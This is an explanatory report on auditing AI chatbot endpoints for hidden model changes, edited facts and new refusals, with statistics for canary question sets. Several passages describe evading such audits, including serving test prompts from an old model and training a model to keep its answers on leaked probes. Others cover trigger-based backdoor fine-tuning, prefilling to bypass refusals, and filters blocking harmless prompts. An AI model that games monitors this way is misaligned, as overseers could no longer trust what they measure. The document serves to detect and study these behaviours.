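where each m̄ is the average number of matches between pairs of answers, either within one collection or across the two. D is near zero for an unchanged model and grows as the collections drift apart. Shuffling gives the p-value, as before.

The test detected quantization and watermarking (hidden statistical patterns that mark a text as machine-written) with a median success rate of 77.4% and a false alarm rate of 5%, using an average of 10 answers per prompt. It also detected fine-tuning on computer code more than half the time after 42 training steps, even though the test prompts came from Wikipedia. Auditing one endpoint cost less than $1, which is cheap for an occasional check but adds up if repeated every hour. The method works with any prompts, so users can test the kind of question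 they actually ask.

### Border inputs

A cheaper method for text-only endpoints is to find prompts for which the model's most likely first tokens have nearly equal probabilities. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) calls these prompts border inputs. Even at a temperature of 0, rounding can determine which of these tokens the model outputs, so the first token varies between requests.

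Such prompts are extremely sensitive to changes in the model. If two tokens have scores that differ by d, the formula for sampling gives the first one a probability of

$$P = \frac{1}{1+e^{-d/T}}$$

In an exact tie, d is 0 and P is 50% at any temperature above 0. If a change to the model raises d to 0.01, P becomes 50.2% at T = 1, which nobody would notice without tens of thousands of requests. But P becomes 73% at T = 0.01 and over 99.99% at T = 0.001. At T = 0.001, the prompt that used to produce two different tokens now almost always produces the same one. A prompt with one clearly favoured token won't reveal the change at these low temperatures, because it produces the same token whether d is 2 or 2.01.

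The method, B3IT (Black-Box Border Input Tracking), works as follows:

1. The program sends thousands of prompts of one token each to the endpoint, three times each at temperature 0, and keeps those that produce more than one answer.
2. It takes five of these border inputs and records 50 answers to each as the reference sample.
3. At each check it sends each of the five prompts three times and compares the answers with the reference.

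Three answers are a very small sample. If a prompt is an even tie between two tokens, the chance that all three answers are the same is 2 × (½)³, or one in four. A program that raised an alarm whenever one of the two tokens failed to appear would therefore give a false alarm a quarter of the time with one prompt, and about three quarters of the time with five.

The experiments instead used the average distance between the old and new answers over all five prompts. For one evenly tied prompt, the distance is 0.5 if all three new answers are the same and about 0.17 if they split two to one. As long as only the two tied tokens appear, the average reaches 0.5 only if each of the five prompts gives the same token three times. The chance of this on an unchanged endpoint is (¼)⁵, or about one in 1,000. Daily checks would then produce one false alarm in almost three years, and hourly checks eight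 or nine a year. The calculation also assumes that the ties are exactly even and the answers independent, but requests sent in the same quiet minute may share a batch size and so tend to agree.

On TinyChange, this time with nine models, B3IT had an AUC of 0.9 at $2.20 a year, enough for a full set of 15 requests every hour. The best other method that used only text, a version of Model Equality Testing run at temperature 0, had an AUC of 0.61 at a similar cost and reached 0.88 at $67 a year. When the change was a single step of fine-tuning, B3IT's AUC was 0.87.

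Chauvin and colleagues found at least one border input on 78% of 131 commercial endpoints, and at least five on 69%. They searched only endpoints with an average price of at most $0.50 per million tokens, so the figures may not hold for the most expensive models. Models that reason before answering cost more to check because the reasoning uses extra tokens. On two endpoints the provider hid the reasoning, so the team couldn't see the first token.

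A separate trial covered 53 endpoints, each checked once a day for 23 days. A change counted only if the average distance stayed below 0.5 for at least four days and then above it for at least four more. This rule excludes nearly all false alarms, but it also misses any alteration that lasts only a weekend. Eight endpoints changed by this criterion. Hourly checks would have cost an average of $0.52 per endpoint per year.

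One of the eight changes occurred on January 29, 2026, when Together AI redirected requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to Ministral-3-14B-Instruct-2512, a different model with twice as many weights. Together AI announced this in its public changelog, but a program that kept requesting the old name would have received the new model's answers without any warning. Two other changes affected the same DeepSeek model at two providers. They may be related to a similar replacement that Together AI had announced six days earlier, but nobody has confirmed this.

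### What an alarm means

Testing an unchanged endpoint every hour with the usual 5% threshold for a p-value would trigger about 440 false alarms a year. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) describes Stability Monitor, a system that deals with this by accumulating evidence over successive tests and raising an alarm only when the total passes a threshold. For each test, it sends 800 short requests and compares the first tokens of the answers with those in the reference sample. Unlike B3IT, it uses the same prompts for every endpoint. A B3IT user may have to search for new border inputs after each change, because border inputs for one model are rarely border inputs for another.

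When Leshin and colleagues altered a model on their own server, Stability Monitor detected changes to the model family, version, serving software and quantization at the next test. It took 18 tests to detect a drop in temperature from 0.7 to 0.6, and it raised no false alarms.

A correct alarm can still have a harmless cause. In December 2025, Stability Monitor flagged a change in an endpoint run by the company Parasail. The company confirmed that one of its machines had failed and that it had switched to another hardware provider, so the weights may not have changed at all. Some endpoints also vary so much that alarms mean little. In November 2025, nearly every test of the model Kimi-K2-0905-Instruct on DeepInfra signalled a change, while the same model was stable throughout on the endpoint run by its developer, Moonshot.

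Sometimes the pattern of a change helps to narrow down the cause. Hu, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *RESF*, use the fact that a new temperature raises all the probabilities to the same power and rescales them to add up to 1. If no single power turns the old probabilities into the new ones, something other than the temperature has changed. That could be the weights, but it could also be the system prompt.

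These tests can also miss a real change. A filter that blocks only answers about Ada Morell will never affect the response to "x". A change made only to a company's chatbot won't show up on its API, as with Grok in November 2025. Logprob tracking and B3IT check only the first token, so they would miss a setting that makes long answers end sooner. A dishonest provider could also recognise the test requests and send them to the old model. Chauvin and colleagues argue that this would be risky, because it could create detectable inconsistencies elsewhere and would damage the provider's reputation more than the hidden update itself. That seems right for a company trying to save money on chips, but less convincing for a government or an intruder already set on deceiving people, and an hourly request for "x" is easy to spot. Changing the prompts from time to time and keeping them private would help.

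### Would one edited fact set off an alarm?

Nobody seems to know whether change detectors can detect edits to single facts. A non-exhaustive literature search found no test of any detector on such edits. TinyChange contains none, and neither do the published tests of Model Equality Testing or Stability Monitor.

The nearest evidence comes from methods for detecting tampering. In *ESF*, Bai, Hu and colleagues (2025) consider an owner who uploads a model to a cloud company and wants the public to be able to check that the company hasn't altered it. The owner uses the model's weights to construct prompts whose answers are unusually sensitive to changes in the model, and records the 50 most likely first tokens for each prompt. If the cloud model's first token isn't on the list for that prompt, the checker concludes that someone has altered the model.

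With five such prompts, ESF detected at least 99.2% of altered models in every test, including those with LoRA fine-tuning. To test tampering with quite narrow effects, the researchers fine-tuned models on 5,000 examples, 500 of which contained a trigger meant to produce a particular wrong answer. ESF caught at least 99.6% of these models with five prompts, none of which had to contain the trigger.

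RESF, a later method from some of the same researchers, detected even lighter training. With five prompts, it flagged 98.8% of models that had been fine-tuned for 10 steps on a similar dataset, and it gave false alarms on 0.01% to 0.54% of unaltered models.

ESF's prompts look like gibberish, so a provider could easily recognise them. When the researchers made them resemble normal text, the detection rate fell to 93.4% with five prompts and 27.6% with one. Attackers who obtained the prompts could also train the model to keep its old answers to them, and a single leaked prompt then detected nothing. Prompts that had not leaked still worked well.

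These results show that a change with a narrow purpose can be easy to detect, but they all involve ordinary training, which affects many inputs. ROME is designed to avoid this. The key for "x" should have so little in common with Morell's that an edit barely shifts the response to "x". AlphaEdit is designed to disturb other inputs even less.

The theory behind the detectors doesn't settle whether they would catch a targeted edit either. The B3IT paper proves that, as the temperature approaches 0, a tied prompt becomes sensitive to arbitrarily small changes in almost any direction. A random change would almost certainly be covered, but an editor chooses the direction to leave other answers alone, so an edit might be an exception. ESF's analysis likewise assumes that tampering changes the weights at random, equally in all directions. However, edits always have some side effects, and even a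 tiny one may be enough to affect a tied prompt. This would be fairly easy to test by adding ROME, MEMIT and AlphaEdit to TinyChange, since the benchmark's code is public and its models are small.

Some research tackles the narrower problem of detecting whether a particular fact has been edited. *Benchmarking Safety Risks of Knowledge-Intensive Reasoning under Malicious Knowledge Editing* (2026) describes a small classifier that uses the outputs and internal activity of GPT-2 XL to distinguish edited facts from unedited ones with high accuracy. However, the checker must already suspect the right fact, and according to the paper, such detection doesn't generalise well. Harmful edits are also more likely to go unnoticed as editing methods become more precise, according to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of models.

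The safest assumption for now is that the prompt "x" will reveal a new model, a quantized one or a round of ordinary fine-tuning, but may well miss a change to Morell's birthplace. Logprob tracking works just as well with the prompt "Ada Morell was born in the city of", and running it once an hour would cost about 40 cents a year at the GPT-4.1 prices used above. This would detect a drift from Turin towards Lyon before most users saw a wrong answer. But it would cover only that one fact, and someone has to choose which facts to watch.

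## Building and running a fixed set of factual questions

A canary set is a fixed set of questions that a checker asks each version of a model to see whether particular answers have changed. For example, a newsroom could write 1,000 questions and ask a chatbot all of them after every update.

### Choosing the facts

The newsroom might choose 400 contested facts, 400 control facts and 200 stable facts that nobody disputes, such as the atomic number of tin. The stable facts show how well a version answers factual questions in general.

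Every fact needs a documented answer, with its source and the date someone last checked it. The answer also shouldn't change over time. *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, a report by the British fact-checking charity Full Fact, found that chatbots sometimes presented outdated information as current or missed a change in a policy or figure. "What is the weekly rate of asylum support?" is therefore a poor test question, because a new answer may only mean that the model now has the current rate. Adding a date to the question mostly solves this problem.

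A contested fact is one that somebody has a motive to alter. It should still be well established, like the inquiry's count of 212 dead at the Velmar Dam, which the dam's owners might prefer people to forget. Other candidates are the death toll of a crackdown, an election result and a product's safety record. Known propaganda is a good source of ideas. For NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), researchers at NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, wrote 30 questions based on false narratives pushed by China, Iran and Russia. The narratives had all appeared since December 2025, so the questions mostly test how a chatbot handles recent claims. Older facts are better for detecting a change to what the model has learned.

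Each control fact should resemble one contested fact in everything except the motive for altering it. A control for Morell's birthplace could be the birthplace of another Italian engineer of her generation, whose birthplace the model gets right equally often. It shouldn't be another fact about Morell, because an edit to her birthplace could easily change that fact too.

The newsroom then has to drop questions that the model answers inconsistently. *KBF* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to do this when checking whether a company that resells access to a model is really serving that model. A program asks each candidate question several times with different wordings and settings, and keeps it only if all the answers agree, even if they are wrong. The questions cover obscure facts because a model's consistent mistakes about these help distinguish it from other models.

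Questions that pass such a screening will still look a little less stable when asked again, because some passed by luck. When Fang and colleagues asked four models the questions they had kept, the new answers matched the recorded ones only 84% to 93% of the time. A newsroom that used the screening answers as its reference sample could mistake this drop for an alteration. It should discard the screening answers and collect new ones, and screen contested and control facts by the same rule.

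### Writing the questions

One question per fact isn't enough, because an alteration may affect some wordings and not others.

| Form | Example | Why include it |
|---|---|---|
| Direct question | Where was Ada Morell born? | Shows the answer most users would get |
| Paraphrase | Which city was Ada Morell's birthplace? | Shows whether the change depends on the wording |
| Reverse | Which dam engineer was born in Turin? | An edit may work in only one direction |
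| Comparison | Was Ada Morell born in Turin or Lyon? | Makes a vague model choose |
| Consequence | In which country was Ada Morell born? | May still get the old answer |
| Translation | Dove è nata Ada Morell? | A change may affect only one language |

Luo and colleagues' benchmark also includes "conflict" questions, which test for remnants of the old belief. Its four-option format makes scoring easy, but a model that guesses at random will be right about a quarter of the time.

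In multiple-choice questions, the right answer should appear equally often in each position, and "yes" should be right for half of the yes-or-no questions. Otherwise, a model that starts to favor the first option, or "no", will seem to have gained or lost knowledge.

Questions about a fact's consequences can expose a narrow edit, but early models often failed reversed and two-step questions even when no one had tampered with them, which made these questions less useful for detecting tampering. Queen and Zou (2026), in *The shelf life of LLM findings*, found that both weaknesses persist in recent models but are smaller.

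Each translation of the questions needs its own reference sample, since models may be much less accurate in some languages than in others. Sadeghi, Labbe and colleagues (2025), in *AI Misinformation Monitor*, tested ten chatbots on news topics in seven languages. In Russian and Chinese, more than half of the responses either contained a false claim or gave no answer. If the only earlier record is in English, a false answer in Russian is not evidence that the model has been altered.

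Asking about the same fact in several wordings adds little precision to an average score. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) describes a question set that measures changes in how a model behaves, such as whether it accepts being shut down. Each question has six paraphrases, but Kaplan treats the question as the independent unit because answers to its paraphrases tend to go wrong together. If the newsroom asks about 400 facts in six ways each, an average over all 2,400 answers is only slightly less uncertain, if at all, than an average over 400 answers, one per fact.

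### Keeping the set private

A company could train a model to keep its old answers to any test questions the company has seen. The newsroom might therefore publish only 200 questions, so that others can repeat its test, and keep 800 private. If the model's answers to the public questions stay the same while its answers to similar private ones change, someone may have trained it to preserve the public answers.

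Secrecy creates a different problem, which is that readers can't tell whether the newsroom wrote a damning question after seeing the answer. It can prove that it didn't by publishing a hash, a short code computed from a file that changes if any part of the file changes:

1. Put each question in its own file, with the accepted answers, the source and a long random string.
2. Compute a hash of each file and publish the list of hashes somewhere that keeps a reliable date.
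3. Do the same with the reference sample as soon as it is complete.
4. If an answer changes, release the files for that question, so that anyone can compute the hashes again and compare them with the published ones.

The random string stops outsiders from guessing a short question and checking the guess by computing its hash. Separate files let the newsroom reveal the question about Morell without exposing the other 799.

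The chatbot's operator still receives every question when the newsroom runs the test. Fang and colleagues make their questions harder to recognise by using ones that resemble ordinary requests and that a program can easily replace. The newsroom can also spread its requests over several days and accounts. If the developer has published the weights, the newsroom can collect the reference sample on its own computers without revealing anything to the operator.

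A question has leaked if it appears online with its answer, and the newsroom should assume that any question it has released as evidence has leaked too. A replacement question needs a new reference sample from the current version of the model, so it can't detect earlier changes. It's therefore best to write spare questions in advance and record the model's answers to them from the start.

### Scoring the answers

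Scoring must record separately whether an answer is correct and whether it differs from the model's earlier answer. Here are some possible results for a question about the number of deaths at the Velmar Dam.

| Usual answer before | Answer now | Accuracy | Changed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 212 | "The flood killed 212 people" | Right | No |
| 212 | "40" | Wrong | Yes |
| 212 | "Many people died" | Vague | Yes |
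| 212 | "I can't discuss that" | Refusal | Yes |
| 40 | "40" | Wrong | No |
| 40 | "212" | Right | Yes |

The fifth row is a mistake the model has always made, and the last is probably an improvement. A single accuracy score would count the fifth row against the new version and treat the second, third and fourth rows alike. "Many people died" is true, so a scorer needs a written rule for it, for example that an answer is vague if it omits a number the question asked for.

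Combining these categories can make a trend look quite different. beSpacific's *Chatbots Spread Falsehoods 35% of the Time* reports that ten leading chatbots repeated false claims in 35% of NewsGuard's tests in August 2025, up from 18% a year earlier. The share of questions they declined to answer fell from 31% to zero. If the remaining responses were all correct, correct responses also rose, from 51% to 65%. Among the questions the chatbots did answer, the share of false answers rose from 26% to 35%, much less than the near doubling across all tests. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) attributes the change partly to web search, which developers had added in the meantime, so these rates could change without anyone altering a fact in the models.

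A program can recognise "212" in most answers, but longer ones may need a person or another AI model to judge them. If an AI judge's developer updates it between two rounds, the scores can change even if the tested model hasn't. The newsroom can avoid this by having the same judge score old and new answers together, in random order and without dates. Kaplan points out that the judge's biases then largely cancel out, provided it makes the same mistakes on both sets of answers. In Kaplan's experiments, most of the noise came from the tested model rather than the judge, so asking more questions improved precision more than a better judge would have.

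### How many answers each question needs

If the newsroom tested 1,000 unchanged questions at the usual threshold of 0.05, it could get up to 50 false alarms. The simplest correction, named after the mathematician Carlo Bonferroni, divides the threshold by the number of questions:

$$\frac{0.05}{1000} = 0.00005$$

The chance of even one false alarm in the whole set is then at most 5%.

Imagine the clearest possible alteration, in which the model always said "212" before the update and always says "40" after it. Fisher's exact test gives the probability that chance alone would divide the answers so neatly. With n answers from each version, there are C(2n, n) ways to deal the 2n answers into two equal groups, and in only two of them does each group contain a single answer. So

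$$p = \frac{2}{\binom{2n}{n}}$$

With five answers from each version, p is 2/252, or about 0.008. That would be convincing if the newsroom had asked only one question, but it isn't low enough for 1,000. With eight answers from each, p is about 0.00016, still too high. With nine, it is 2/48,620, or about 0.00004, just below the threshold.

The two samples can differ in size. If they do, only one way of dividing the answers between them is as extreme as a complete flip, so p is 1 divided by the number of possible divisions.

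| Answers before the update | Answers after the update | p for a complete flip |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 0.008 |
| 9 | 9 | 0.00004 |
| 20 | 5 | 0.00002 |
| 50 | 3 | 0.00004 |

A large reference sample therefore makes every later check cheaper.

Asking 1,000 questions nine times each takes 9,000 requests. At $2 per million tokens read and $8 per million written, with 30 tokens in each question and 20 in each answer, this would cost about $2. If the model also wrote 500 tokens of reasoning before each answer, that would add $36. The working time needed to find 1,000 documented facts and write the questions would cost far more.

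Nine answers from each version are enough only if the model never slips, and even the best models do. The highest score on Google DeepMind's Humanity's First Exam, which measures how often models get easy questions right every time, is 92.4% (Rojas, 2026, *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent*). If one of the nine answers before the update was wrong, the p-value for the flip rises to 0.0004, and the newsroom would miss the flip. Eleven answers from each version allow for one slip in total, and 13 allow for one in each version.

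Detecting a partial change takes many more answers. Suppose the share of "212" answers falls from 88% to 70%. The newsroom would need roughly 240 answers from each version to have a four-in-five chance of detecting this at the corrected threshold. If the endpoint returns logprobs, they would show the same shift in far fewer requests.

Repeating the test raises the chance of a false alarm. If the newsroom runs the set every week and wants at most a 5% chance of a false alarm in a year, it has to divide 0.05 by 52,000 instead of 1,000. Detecting a complete flip then takes 12 answers from each version, which allows two answers to each of six paraphrases. Both versions should get the same mix of paraphrases, or the effect of wording could be mistaken for a change in the model.

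The calculation also assumes that the answers are independent. A service that caches its answers could return the same answer 12 times, which would amount to only one independent answer. Asking at different times over several days helps to avoid this.

If a model answers the death toll question correctly nine times in a row, it hasn't switched entirely to a false figure, but it could still be giving the wrong one to about a quarter of users. A model that gives a false answer 28% of the time has a 5% chance of being right nine times in a row.

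### Testing the set before relying on it

The newsroom can check all of this by running its question set twice on the same model version, which Kaplan calls a null test. The difference between the two runs should be close to zero. Any larger difference must come from chance, the serving system or the scoring, and a difference between versions has to exceed it before anyone should believe the model has changed.

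Kaplan also tested the question set on changes of known strength, made by training two small open models on medical advice and varying the share that was subtly harmful. The equivalent for factual questions would be to edit some of the contested facts in an open model with ROME or AlphaEdit and count how many edits the set detects. This would show how well the questions and scoring work, but not whether the newsroom has chosen the right facts.

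One of Kaplan's results suggests running the set with the model's reasoning both on and off. When Qwen3.5-9B reasoned before answering, training on data that was up to three-quarters harmful had no visible effect on its behaviour. With reasoning off, its behaviour got steadily worse as the harmful share increased. The study measured behaviour such as self-interest, not factual recall, so the result may not apply to an altered birthplace. However, reasoning might lead a model to reject Lyon as Morell's birthplace because it conflicts with other facts the model has learned about Morell. The edit would then appear in the model's answers if an operator shortened the reasoning to save money.

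### Separating a targeted change from a general one

A new version may simply be better or worse at answering questions. The best-known example of how hard this is to judge, now mostly of historical interest, is *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023), which compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on the same tasks. Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* reports that, in the first version of the study, GPT-4 correctly identified 97.6% of 500 prime numbers in March and 2.4% in June.

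The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor objected in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* (AI as Normal Technology) that all 500 numbers were prime, so "yes" was always the right answer. They added 500 numbers that weren't prime and found that the March version called almost everything prime, while the June version called almost everything composite. Neither version was really checking for divisors, so the change in the model's usual answer was no evidence that it had lost an ability.

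Chen and colleagues later included 500 composite numbers, and GPT-4's accuracy still fell from 84.0% to 51.1%. The two results probably differ because the teams chose their composites differently. Narayanan and Kapoor excluded any number with a factor below 30, whereas Chen and colleagues' random numbers included easy ones such as 16,450, which is obviously even. Controls that are easier or harder than the questions they should match can therefore change the conclusion.

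The study's programming test had a similar scoring problem. The share of GPT-4's answers that ran without errors and passed basic tests fell from 52% to 10%, but only because the June version put formatting marks around its code. With the extra text removed, the share instead rose from 52% to 70%.

Narayanan and Kapoor's distinction between behaviour and ability matters less when checking for altered facts, because a user who is wrongly told that 40 people died has been misinformed even if the weights still contain the right number. But the distinction does limit what the newsroom can conclude, since a new answer alone doesn't show that the model has lost the old fact.

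Other parts of the study are good examples to follow when designing a canary set. GPT-3.5's answers to 27% of 1,506 opinion questions changed between March and June. When Chen and colleagues ran the same version twice, only 2.8% of the answers differed for March and 7.0% for June, so chance could explain only a small part of the change. On a medical licensing exam, GPT-4's accuracy fell only from 86.6% to 82.4%, but 12.2% of its answers changed. The June version corrected some mistakes and made new ones, and average accuracy largely hides such changes.

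The figures describe models from more than three years ago. Queen and Zou have since tested 50 published findings about language models on 20 newer models, and report that 44% of the effects have largely disappeared.

The newsroom can use matched controls to subtract a general change. In the invented results below, a question counts as right if most of its answers were right.

| Group | Right before | Right after | Questions that got worse | Questions that got better |
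|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 contested facts | 92% | 85% | 34 | 6 |
| 400 control facts | 91% | 90% | 12 | 8 |

Accuracy fell by seven percentage points on the contested facts and by one on the controls, a difference of six points. If the 800 questions are treated as independent, the 95% confidence interval for that difference runs from about 2.3 to 9.7 points, so chance is an unlikely explanation. If accuracy had fallen by seven points in both groups, the likely cause would be a weaker or quantized model, or a fault in the serving system.

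This comparison is good at detecting a campaign to alter many facts but almost useless for detecting a change to one. A single altered answer moves the average of 400 by a quarter of a percentage point, well within the margin of error. To detect a single change, the newsroom needs the separate test of each question, and the controls then help to interpret the result. If the model's answer about Morell's birthplace changes while its answers for her control and the stable facts stay the same, a general decline in accuracy is a poor explanation.

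A clear difference between the results for contested facts and controls doesn't prove that somebody meant to deceive. A developer might have trained the model to be more cautious about politics, which would affect many contested facts and few controls. Web search could have the same effect, since people write more falsehoods about contested subjects. Running the questions with search turned off, where the service allows it, helps rule out that second explanation.

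### Question sets in use

The clearest published example of comparing versions on the same questions is a 2025 New York Times test of Grok. According to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers*, reporters put 41 political questions from NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, to Grok through its API, with system prompts xAI had used at different times. One question was whether the political left or right had been more violent since 2016. With the May 16 prompt, Grok declined to choose a side without "neutral statistics". With the July 6 prompt, which told it to be "politically incorrect", Grok said the left was associated with more violent incidents.

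By July 11, xAI's updates had moved the answers to the right on more than half of the questions, particularly those about government and the economy. About a third of the answers, mostly on social issues, had moved to the left, according to a Times passage quoted in FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences* (2025). An average over all 41 questions would have hidden some of this movement.

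As a control, the test included "Unprompted Grok", a version xAI sold to businesses without the editorial instructions. It gave much more neutral answers to the same questions, which is good evidence that the prompts caused the slant. However, the reporters recreated the older versions instead of recording them at the time, so they could have missed a change to the weights or filters that didn't appear in any prompt. Many political questions also have no documented answer, so a checker can show that an answer changed but can't mark either version as wrong. For example, Here & Now's *Why Elon Musk's Grok chatbot sounds an awful lot like Musk himself* (2025) describes how Grok first named misinformation as the greatest threat to Western civilization and then, after Musk promised a fix, named low fertility rates.

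NewsGuard's recurring audits have documented answers because they use claims that its staff have shown to be false. The *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) tested 11 chatbots on 10 such claims in January, and the chatbots repeated them more than 28% of the time. NewsGuard tested the same 11 services again in May. The claims come from false stories spreading in the news, so a difference between two rounds could come from changes in the questions as easily as from changes in the chatbots.

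Some of these reports also give only a combined result for all the chatbots. NewsGuard says that naming the worst performer would distract from an industry-wide problem. That is reasonable for its purpose, but combined figures can hide a large change in one service. In the August 2025 audit, which did name the chatbots, Claude repeated only 10% of the false claims. Perplexity repeated almost half, although it had debunked every false claim a year earlier, as The Decoder reported.

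Full Fact's project comes closer to a canary set. Its staff asked leading chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks in 2026, and checked the responses to 22 of them by hand against benchmark answers. The questions ranged from simple facts to subjects such as voter ID. One of the five scoring criteria was whether a chatbot gave materially the same answer over time and when the question was reworded. Many answers were reliable, and no chatbot repeated the central falsehood behind the more sensitive questions, but a few answers were clearly inconsistent. Daily repetition shows how much answers vary in an ordinary week, which helps avoid mistaking normal variation for the effect of an update. Full Fact has published the questions and benchmark answers, so it would need new questions to catch a company that wanted to hide a change.

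Longer projects can run out of models to test. In *Auditing a Moving Target*, Facchini (2026) repeated the same fairness audit three times over 13 months, with a total of 248,400 requests. Each model decided whether to invest in a start-up, and within each study only the founder's name and university varied. Of the four models tested in September 2025, providers had retired two by the following September and withdrawn another from the service Facchini used to reach it. The fourth was still available under the same name, but its preference for founders from elite universities had shrunk by about a fifth. Facchini recommends that every response identify the exact version that produced it. Until providers do that, the newsroom should record its full reference sample when a version is released, because providers give anywhere from six months' notice to none before changing or retiring a model.

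## Testing for new refusals and finding where they come from

If the newsroom's canary set shows that a chatbot no longer gives the death toll at the Velmar Dam, the newsroom has to work out whether the chatbot is refusing or lacks the number, and then which part of the system changed.

### What counts as a refusal

A system can withhold an answer without ever writing "I can't".

| Response to "How many people died at the Velmar Dam?" | Type |
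|---|---|
| "I can't discuss that" | Open refusal |
| "The dam powered three towns. Shall I explain its turbines?" | Change of subject |
| "The dam burst in 1974 after weeks of rain" | Partial answer |
| "I have no information about casualties" | Claim not to know |
| An error code and no text | Block by a filter |

Counting only open refusals can mislead. *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations* (2024) reports tests of older models on two sets of requests. The models withheld help about equally often, in 29.9% of cases for the first set and 28.2% for the second. These totals include requests the models evaded without openly refusing, which made up 17.5% of the first set and 21.4% of the second. The models openly refused 12.4% of the first set and 6.8% of the second, so by that count alone the first set looks almost twice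 as restricted.

The type of refusal can also depend on the language of the request. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, put political requests to ten models. When they repeated part of the test in Chinese, the Chinese-developed models shifted from openly refusing towards changing the subject. Counting only open refusals would have understated how much these models withheld in Chinese.

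Programs that search for phrases such as "I'm sorry" overcount some models' refusals and undercount others'. In *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026), a phrase search put the refusal rate of OpenAI's GPT-5 mini at 32.8%, while a judge that assessed the whole response put it at 20.9%. The model often opened with a refusal phrase and then answered. For Claude Opus 5, which refuses more conversationally, the search found 7.0% and the judge 11.5%. An update that changed only a model's phrasing could therefore look like a change in what it refuses.

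People also need to check the judge's decisions. Liu and colleagues had two AI reviewers label each response, then compared their consensus with human labels for 480 responses. Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance, was 0.94. The two human labelers agreed with each other slightly less, at 0.89.

The newsroom should count blocks separately from refusals, because a block may mean that the model never received the question. Of the 7,664 prompts in the *Door-in-the-Face* study, an input filter stopped 794 before they reached Opus 5, and the model refused another 790. Other people had labelled 517 of the blocked prompts as harmless. In the same screening, GPT-5.6 Sol had 146 policy blocks and GPT-5 mini had none. A stricter or looser filter could therefore greatly change Opus 5's refusal rate without any change to the model's weights.

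It's also a mistake to score a refusal as a neutral answer. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) measures how far models shift their answers towards the user's views. For Google's Gemma, the shift on climate questions was 0.20 among genuine answers, but 0.69 when the researchers scored each refusal as the midpoint of the scale. Gemma's refusals went to the sceptical users, so the scoring created most of the apparent shift. Because a chatbot can answer one person and refuse another who asks the same question on the same day, depending on what they have told it about themselves, the newsroom should ask from accounts with no history.

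### Telling a refusal from missing knowledge

The answer "I have no information about casualties" may be true, since small models store little information about obscure dams and unlearning can actually remove a fact. The simplest check is a multiple-choice question, such as "Did 40, 85, 212 or 600 people die?" If the newsroom shuffles the options each time, a model that is guessing will pick the right figure five times in a row only about once in a thousand attempts. The newsroom can also ask the model to correct the sentence "The flood killed 40 people". If the model changes 40 to 212, it still stores the correct figure.

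Liu and colleagues used a similar approach on the four main Chinese models in their study. They asked each model to classify requests for help with political activities by how far each request would help people to organise, instead of asking the model to fulfil them. The models could distinguish criticism of a government from organising against it, yet they still refused some requests that involved only criticism. The broad refusals therefore did not come from an inability to make this distinction.

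Another technique, prefilling, is to write the first words of the model's reply or reasoning and let the model continue. *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* (Rager, Wendler and colleagues, 2025) demonstrates this on the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1. When asked about Tiananmen Square in 1989, the model ended its reasoning almost at once and declined to answer. When the researchers prefilled its reasoning with "I know that", it described the student-led protests.

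Rager and colleagues warn that prefilling can put the tester's own assumptions into the answer. A model forced to begin with "The number of dead was" will produce some number whether or not it has learned the right one. The newsroom can control for this by asking about a dam that never existed. If the model gives a death toll for that dam too, a forced answer about Velmar is weak evidence unless the answer is consistently 212.

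Reasoning that stops abruptly suggests a refusal but doesn't prove one. In a balanced set of 300 responses from DeepSeek-R1-70B, a smaller model in the same family, it occurred in 96% of refusals, but only 60% of the responses where it occurred were refusals. The others included ordinary short answers and longer ones that followed the official Chinese position. A researcher with access to the weights can also look for internal features linked to censorship.

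### Refusals on political subjects

Recent models have fairly low overall refusal rates on political requests. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026) reports 1% for GPT-5.5, 3% for Claude Opus 4.7, 7% for DeepSeek V4 Pro, 8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 10% for Grok 4.3. It also reports how often each model added caveats or opposing arguments when a user had asked for one side. Claude did so in 42% of cases and DeepSeek in 27%. Counting these responses as refusals would make Claude's refusal rate higher than DeepSeek's instead of lower.

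DeepSeek's position in the middle of that list may seem surprising, since Liu and colleagues cite Pan and Xu (2026), who found that Chinese models refused politically sensitive requests much more often than other models did. Part of the explanation may be that averages over many political subjects hide restrictions on a few. Liu and colleagues' own comparison between countries was inconclusive. They matched 58 harmful political requests, such as help with manipulating an election, with 58 harmful non-political ones of similar severity. The gap in refusals between four Chinese and four American models was 18.4 percentage points wider for the political requests. But about a quarter of the 70 possible ways to split the eight models into two groups of four gave a result at least as large. Without GPT-4o and Gemini 3.5 Flash, this figure was −0.9 points.

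Their stronger evidence comes from giving the same model nearly identical requests. The 216 requests covered 18 lawful, non-violent topics, each in 12 versions. The versions varied the place (China, a foreign democracy or a fictional setting), whether the request supported or opposed the government, and whether it involved organising people or only expressing an opinion. Another 12 requests had no political content. Requests that differed only in place were identical except for the city names and the word for the government.

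Chinese-developed models refused much more often when a request was set in China. They refused at about the same rate for foreign and fictional places, so mentioning a city was not in itself the reason. They also refused more when a request involved organising people, even peacefully and in support of the government. Open-weight models showed the same difference between China and other places, which suggests that at least some of the restriction is in the weights. The study can't identify the cause, because training data, safety training and company policy could all produce this pattern.

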